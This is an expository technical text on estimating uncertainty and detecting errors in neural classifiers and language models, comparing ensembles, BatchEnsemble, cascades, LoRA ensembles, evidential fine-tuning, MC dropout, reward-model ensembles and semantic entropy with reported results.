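Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so a method that uses more computing has an advantage regardless of its design. Comparing an ensemble with one of its members helps a user who already has one network and is thinking of adding more. Someone starting with a fixed amount of computing could instead train a single larger network. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples a network's weights and arithmetic, so the fair comparison for a four-member ensemble is one network about twice as wide as each member.

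The budget should cover a method's whole life:

total computing = training and tuning + number of predictions × computing per prediction

If a classifier will make few predictions, training accounts for most of the compute, and MC dropout takes little in total. If it will make billions, a method that needs only one pass per prediction has a large advantage. For a fixed total compute, the best method is the one that leaves the fewest silent failures, measured by AUGRC or at the threshold the user will apply.

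In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) trained five sizes each of EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2, two families of efficient image classifiers, on ImageNet. They compared two-member ensembles with larger single networks from the same family, counting the multiplications and additions for each image. One measure was the coverage each could reach with a 5% error rate among accepted predictions.

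The ensembles reached greater coverage than single networks with the same operation count, but only at higher operation counts. This suggests enlarging a small network first, then adding a second member once further enlargement improves coverage little. Every network trained for 250 passes through the data, so models with equal operation counts per image also took roughly the same amount of computation to train.

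Xia and Bouganis also found that ensembles gave more reliable improvements than larger networks on out-of-distribution data. This finding and that of Abe and colleagues may be compatible, because Abe and colleagues tested shifted images of classes the networks were trained on, while Xia and Bouganis used images from classes that were not in the training data. Xia and Bouganis tested only convolutional networks and ensembles with two members.

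### Members that share weights

Gillis and Trappenberg observe that an ensemble generally needs more computing resources when each member duplicates more of the network, and that separately trained full networks give the best uncertainty estimates. Most substitutes that need fewer resources duplicate less of the network, and their members differ less.

BatchEnsemble, which Yeming Wen, Dustin Tran and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2020, stores one shared weight matrix W for each layer. Member i has two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ, which rescale the rows and columns:

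Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024 of its own. Four separate copies would need over a million weights. All members can run in one batch, though each must still multiply its own rescaled input by W, so the method saves memory but not arithmetic.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* compared it with other methods using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with four members or dropout passes each.

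| Method | Weights, millions | Training time | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.17 | 15 min | 94.1% | None |
| MC dropout | 11.17 | 18 min | 93.6% | 0.022 |
| Deep ensemble | 44.71 | 75 min | 95.2% | 0.037 |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.22 | 61 min | 93.8% | 0.002 |

BatchEnsemble took four times as long to train as the single network and was no more accurate. Training took longer because the researchers repeated every example four times so that each member saw all the data. Splitting each batch between the members would be faster, but each member would then see only a quarter of the data in each pass.

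The low mutual information fits the earlier finding that the members almost never disagreed. A version with more freedom to vary the weights raised mutual information to 0.010 but lowered accuracy to 93.1%. Wen and colleagues reported better results with wider and deeper networks, which they trained for 250 to 375 passes through the data instead of 75. The 2026 researchers attribute most of the gap to this difference in scale, so their finding may not hold for larger networks.

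Shallow ensembles duplicate only the last layer or last few layers. *Asymmetric Duos* says they help less, and less consistently, than deep ensembles, and that they sometimes do worse than single networks at selective classification.

Packed ensembles, which Olivier Laurent and colleagues introduced in 2022, keep the members' weights separate but make each member narrower. All the members run inside one network, each with its own group of channels. If four members are each half as wide as the original network, each has about a quarter of its weights, so together they need about as many weights and as much computation as the original. They can learn different solutions because they share no weights. But each member is a smaller network and probably less accurate on its own, so averaging their predictions has to make up for that loss before it brings any gain. The approach therefore suits networks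 that are wider than their task requires.

### One network taught by an ensemble

Distillation, described earlier for Dirichlet networks, can also train an ordinary "student" network to reproduce an ensemble's averaged probabilities. In the worked example, training five members and a student of the same size would take 288 GPU-hours. Each prediction would then need only one forward pass.

An ordinary student network doesn't retain the members' disagreement, though a Dirichlet student like the one Shen and colleagues trained can. Losing this information may matter little for detecting ordinary errors, since the highest averaged probability has usually been a better score than disagreement.

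The choice of images for distillation matters more. Large networks often classify their training images perfectly and with high confidence, so the members' average prediction on those images may contain little beyond the original labels. Distilling on images that the members did not train on captures more of what an ensemble adds. The user has to have such images, but they don't need labels, because the ensemble provides the targets.

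### A small second network

Asymmetric Duos reduces the computation an ensemble needs by pairing a large network with a much smaller one. For example, a ConvNeXt-Base network with an ImageNet accuracy of 84.1% needs 15 billion operations per image, and a possible partner with an accuracy of 79.7% needs 1.6 billion. Adding the partner raises the computation per prediction by about 11%, whereas adding a second ConvNeXt-Base would double it.

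The pair's logits are a weighted sum:

combined logits = a × large network's logits + b × small network's logits

The user chooses the weights a and b to minimise the loss on validation data, which takes seconds once both networks' outputs are stored. If the small network doesn't help, b can be zero. The weights are essential because very unequal pairs did much worse with plain averaging than the large network did alone.

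Across several image datasets, pairs that added at least 10% to the computing were consistently more accurate than the large network alone. Pairs with smaller partners were no more accurate, and occasionally slightly less. Failure AUROC rose in almost all cases. It also rose when the researchers kept the large network's predicted classes and used the pair only for the confidence score, so the improvement did not come only from a different set of errors. This makes the method one of the more convincing low-compute substitutes for an ensemble, particularly for large pretrained networks, whose fine-tuned copies are often too similar to form a good one.

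### Calling more members only when they might matter

A cascade runs one member first and runs the next only for some inputs, usually those on which the first member's confidence is low. This improves accuracy with little extra computation, because a second member is most likely to correct low-confidence predictions.

Xia and Bouganis point out that the usual rule is inefficient when a system also refers doubtful cases to a person. Suppose a clinic refers the 40% of scans with the lowest confidence. If the cascade runs the second member on the lowest 30%, it uses all the extra computing on scans that the clinic would have referred anyway. Xia and Bouganis propose running it only on inputs near the referral threshold, such as those between the 25th and 55th percentiles of confidence, because a second prediction can most easily change the decision to accept or refer those inputs.

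This window contains 30% of the inputs, so inputs need an average of 1.3 forward passes instead of 2. At 20 milliseconds per pass, the average response takes 26 milliseconds, though inputs in the window still take 40. Both members also need full training and must stay in memory.

On ImageNet, a cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks reached about the same coverage at a 5% error rate as one larger EfficientNet-B4, with less than 30% of the operations. Near that error rate, the cascade did about as well as the full two-member ensemble. Further from it, the results moved towards those of a single B2, because most inputs near those thresholds never reached the second member. AURC and AUGRC are therefore unsuitable for judging such a cascade, and a clinic that changes its referral threshold has to choose a new window.

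A window also does not protect against the first member's most confident errors, because the cascade does not run the other members on those inputs. A full ensemble can lower the confidence of such a prediction if the other members disagree.

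## Do the same trade-offs hold for language models?

The same trade-offs hold only in part for language models. Ensembles whose members share a pretrained model often gain little accuracy, and dropout confined to a small part of the model hardly changes its answers. Evidential fine-tuning can greatly improve calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, at least when a question has only a few possible answers, but in one study it lowered accuracy by five to seven percentage points. Most of the experiments measure calibration or out-of-distribution detection, so there is less evidence on error detection than for image classifiers.

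### From a vocabulary to a few classes

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments it can write next. For a multiple-choice question, researchers usually keep only the probabilities of the answer tokens, such as A, B, C and D, and rescale them to sum to one. If a model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the rescaled probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The maximum softmax probability is then 0.6, and every method described so far can be used. A free-text answer has no such list of classes, and many strings of tokens can express the same answer.

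Size is the other difference. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) note that one copy of LLaMA-13b, a model with 13 billion weights, takes up 25 GB. Five copies would need 125 GB, and most users can't train five such models from scratch.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids both problems by freezing a pretrained model and training only a small correction, called an adapter, to some of its weight matrices. The corrected matrix is

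W + αBA

where W is frozen, α is a fixed scale, and B and A are thin matrices that share an inner dimension r, the rank. If W has 5,120 rows and columns, it contains 26.2 million weights, but with a rank of 8, B and A together have only 81,920. An adapter for LLaMA-13b takes up about 30 MB.

### Three methods on one shared model

In a LoRA ensemble, the members share a frozen model, and each has its own adapter. The adapter matrix B starts at zero, so every member begins as a copy of the pretrained model. The random starting values of the other matrix, A, make the members diverge during training. Wang and colleagues trained five adapters for LLaMA-13b on each of six sets of multiple-choice questions. The ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than single adapters, and they did better than MC dropout.

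Sharing the frozen model saves storage, but each input still needs one forward pass per ensemble member. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that a deep ensemble needs about three times the peak memory and training time of one LoRA model.

For MC dropout, Wang and colleagues trained one adapter with dropout on its input. An evidential version changes the output and the loss instead. In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (2025), Li, Rügamer and colleagues apply softplus to the logits of the answer tokens and treat the results as evidence.

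Li and colleagues also propose a variant that discourages extreme evidence. For each answer, the model outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for the logit, and training draws random logits from that distribution. An added penalty is proportional to

½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 2 ln σ)

The μ² term adds 2 to the penalty when the mean is 2 and 50 when the mean is 10, so it penalizes large logits much more heavily. The variant adds less than 2% to the computation of a forward pass.

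The table averages Li and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B over six sets of multiple-choice questions. The out-of-distribution column averages results over three question sets that the model had not trained on and uses the highest average probability as the score. For the last column, the researchers altered 30% of the training labels at random.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Out-of-distribution AUROC | Accuracy with altered labels |
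|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 87.3% | 11.4% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| MC dropout | 87.2% | 11.4% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| Ensemble | 87.2% | 10.3% | 61.6% | 81.0% |
| Evidential | 86.8% | 7.6% | 80.6% | 83.5% |
| Evidential with the new penalty | 87.7% | 3.4% | 88.7% | 83.8% |

MC dropout made practically no difference. This is unsurprising if it acted only inside the adapters, as in Wang and colleagues' version, because the frozen weights are then applied without dropout and only the adapters' small corrections vary between passes.

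The ensemble did not raise accuracy on clean labels, unlike the ensembles in the 2023 study. Overfitting may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the data, and members that overfit tend to make different mistakes, which averaging can correct. The last column fits this explanation, since the ensemble gained two points when its members could memorise wrong labels.

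Evidential training lowered accuracy by half a point on clean labels and raised it by almost five points on altered ones. The plain evidential version achieved nearly all of this gain without the penalty that Li and colleagues credit for it. Squared error is a more likely cause, because it is bounded and so limits how strongly one wrong label can affect training. The small drop on clean labels fits the earlier finding that evidential networks lose the most accuracy when there are many classes.

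The large drop in calibration error is weak evidence about failure detection, and Li and colleagues did not compare their method with temperature scaling. The out-of-distribution result has a different weakness, because the unfamiliar questions also concern science and common sense. The model may answer many of them correctly, and a warning about those would be a false alarm.

### When evidential fine-tuning does cost accuracy

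Chun and colleagues compared how well the methods separated Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers from its wrong ones. They trained the model on each dataset in the ordinary way, then adapted every method on a smaller validation set. The datasets included RACE, which tests reading comprehension, and OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science.

As in the image tests, the metric is the area under the precision-recall curve for correct answers. A random score would have an area about equal to the model's accuracy, so we can roughly correct for accuracy by calculating how much of the gap between that baseline and 100% each method closes. On OpenBookQA, the single model had an accuracy of 87.07% and an area of 96.94%, so it closed 9.87 of 12.93 points, or 76%.

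| Method | RACE accuracy | RACE gap closed | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 89.5% | 72% | 87.1% | 76% |
| MC dropout | 89.7% | 70% | 86.4% | 79% |
| Ensemble of three | 85.8% | 76% | 83.5% | 67% |
| Evidential fine-tuning | 84.9% | 45% | 80.3% | 27% |
| Evidential Transformation Network | 89.7% | 77% | 88.8% | 75% |

Evidential fine-tuning did worst on both accuracy and ranking. Li and colleagues' variant, which Chun and colleagues also tested, lost 3.5 points of accuracy on RACE and 5.5 on OpenBookQA. As on ImageNet, the small fine-tuning dataset probably caused these losses and the ensemble's lower accuracy, so the table is a poor guide to how LoRA ensembles trained on the full data would perform.

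The Evidential Transformation Network, which only rescales the finished model's logits, kept its accuracy. After the correction, its ranking was better than the single model's on RACE and about the same on OpenBookQA. MC dropout was slightly better on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. Neither method gives a user much reason to abandon the softmax score. In their supplement, Chun and colleagues say the benefits of their method are largely empirical and suggest that simple rescaling may succeed because of limitations in how evidential networks are trained.

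### Dropout in models that did not train with it

Many language models train without dropout, so getting several different predictions from them means turning it on after training. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) tested whether this makes the predictions vary. With a dropout rate of 0.1 and three passes, mutual information was above zero for all 500 test sequences in both GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, and the highest token probability changed by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. The score is therefore not constant, but the variation may come from dropout masks damaging a network that never trained with them.

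Forcing dropout on at inference can also make the answers worse. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) found that 10 of 19 models were more accurate with dropout off. In the worst case, the accuracy of a model fine-tuned to answer questions about a passage fell from 73.5% to 49.7%. Highly specialised models lost the most accuracy, mainly on tasks that test memory, while performance on reasoning tasks was fairly stable.

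A user can avoid this loss by taking the answer from an ordinary run and using dropout only for the confidence score. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, did this for mathematics problems with Llama and Qwen models:

1. Generate the reasoning and the final answer with dropout off.
2. Keep that text fixed, turn dropout on and run the model over it several times.
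3. Compute the mutual information between the passes at each token of the final answer.
4. Convert each value into a confidence between 0 and 1 and average them.

The passes sometimes gave different probabilities even when they agreed on the most likely answer, so the score contained information that the answer alone did not. The method still required a search for the best dropout rate for each model. Keeping the reasoning fixed across passes also means the score can miss errors in that reasoning. If the text already contains "7 × 8 = 54", nearly every pass will give 54 a high probability as the final answer.

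Ordinary token probabilities can reveal such a mistake if they cover the whole text. Suppose a response has ten tokens, and the model gave one of them a probability of 0.30 and the other nine, including the final answer, 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.88, well below the answer's 0.99. Ma and colleagues found that scores from the full text had a lower calibration error than scores from the answer alone for every combination of model and dataset, although some confidence intervals overlapped. In several cases the full-text scores also beat the methods that need extra passes.

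### Why disagreement shrinks in large models

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes how disagreement between ensemble members can disappear while the underlying uncertainty remains. Suppose half of all trained networks give a class a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. Two networks drawn at random will often favour opposite answers. If each member is instead the average of 16 such networks, its prediction is usually within about 0.1 of 0.5, so the members nearly agree. As the groups grow, the mutual information, which measures disagreement between members, falls toward zero, even though the networks inside each group disagree as much as before.

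Kirsch showed this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, combined in equal groups of one to twelve. Larger groups had lower mutual information on SVHN house numbers and gradually became worse at detecting that these images were unfamiliar. He suggests that a wide network does something similar internally, because each layer averages over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

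In small networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as width increased, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch extracted ten different subnetworks from one wide network and recovered most of the missing disagreement. But the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, so less disagreement did not mean a worse ranking. Kirsch acknowledges that internal averaging is only one possible explanation, and he did not test language models.

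Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, provide that test. They compared models from several public families, including pairs that differed only in their random starting point, and measured how much averaging two models lowers the loss in predicting the next token. This measure of diversity, introduced earlier for image ensembles, fell in proportion to

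N^(−γ), with γ between 0.118 and 0.200

where N is the number of weights. A model ten times as large therefore has 24% to 37% less disagreement, which is a slow decline rather than a collapse.

As the models grew, the members' shared error, which averaging does not remove, fell faster than their disagreement. Suppose the members have an average loss of 1.00, the ensemble has a loss of 0.95, and the best possible predictor would have a loss of 0.70. Disagreement then accounts for 0.05 of the 0.30 avoidable loss, and shared error accounts for the other 0.25. According to the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in size cuts shared error by 42% to 53%, so disagreement makes up a growing share of the avoidable loss. The exact share depends on an estimate of the best possible loss, which nobody can measure directly. Disagreement shrank more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict, which is encouraging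 for failure detection, although Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not test that.

The more serious problem for LoRA ensembles is that their members share all of their pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that shared the first part of their training, and the longer the shared part was, the less the models disagreed. If the pretrained model has learned a false fact that fine-tuning does not correct, every LoRA member is likely to repeat it, and neither the average prediction nor the mutual information will reveal the error. The weak gains from ensembles of fine-tuned BERT models, described earlier, are consistent with this explanation.

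Users can make the members differ more. *POETS* (2026), which uses an ensemble to guide a search for better outputs, found that raising the rank of its adapters from 16 to 256 increased diversity, and that giving each member a different random weighting of the training examples was also important. Resampling the training examples made image ensembles worse when the networks were trained from scratch. It may do less harm here because every member already has the pretrained model's knowledge, but it cannot remove an error that all the members inherited from that model.

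### Reward models and errors that every member shares

A reward model learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer. It gives each answer a score, r, and the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second is commonly modelled as

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

so a lead of 2 points means a probability of 0.88. This makes it a two-class classifier, and developers use its scores to train language models towards answers that people like. A wrong score can then do more damage than a single wrong prediction, because training steers the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates.

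*RewardUQ* (2026) adapts deep ensembles and MC dropout to reward models. Its ensemble consists of several LoRA adapters, each trained as a separate reward model. Its dropout version uses a language model already fine-tuned on preferences and derives the reward from the probabilities the model gives to an answer. It applies random dropout masks just before the output layer, so only that layer and the reward calculation are repeated for each mask.

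Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from an ensemble's average score can protect training. The table gives an invented example with three reward models and a penalty of one standard deviation.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 1.84 |
| Strangely formatted | 5.0, 1.0, 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.78 | 0.72 |
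| Long, confident and wrong | 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.08 | 2.92 |

The penalty removes the advantage of the strangely formatted answer, which only one member overrates. The long, wrong answer stays first because all three members overrate it. This happens if the people who compared the answers tended to prefer longer ones, since every member learned from their choices. Adding members trained on the same comparisons would not make the ensemble more likely to detect this error.

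Ensemble members with separately pretrained base models could catch errors that come from pretraining, but would require much more compute. Catching errors in the preference data requires different data or a direct check of the answers. Training a language model on the penalised score makes the problem harder, because the model learns to avoid answers on which the members disagree but keeps those that they all score too highly.

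### Sampling several answers instead

For free-text answers, a user can have one model answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree in meaning. This needs no retraining. The usual measure, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. If five answers to a question about the capital of France are "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, France", "The capital is Paris" and "Lyon", they have two meanings, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.50 nats, compared with 1.61 if each string counted as its own group.

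Grouping answers by meaning can also be applied to an ensemble. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) computes semantic entropy over five randomly sampled answers from one model, and separately over one answer from each of five LoRA members. The single model's answers vary because it spreads its probability over several continuations. The paper treats the variation between members, which comes from their different adapters, as uncertainty in the model's knowledge. Both methods need five generated answers per question, but only the ensemble needs five rounds of fine-tuning.

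A few samples can easily miss a possible answer. If a model would give a certain meaning 10% of the time, five samples have a 59% chance of missing it. The usual calculation then divides all the probability among the meanings that did appear. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that an estimate should also account for the meanings that did not.

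Asking the model to check its own answer takes less computation than sampling. In the version Ma and colleagues tested, the confidence score is the probability of "True" relative to "False" when the model evaluates its answer. Adding the True/False question to the end of the original response, instead of submitting the whole text again, cut the extra token processing by 88% and gave similar calibration. But because one model produces both the answer and the check, an error the model has learned can affect both, just as it can make five sampled answers repeat the same mistake.
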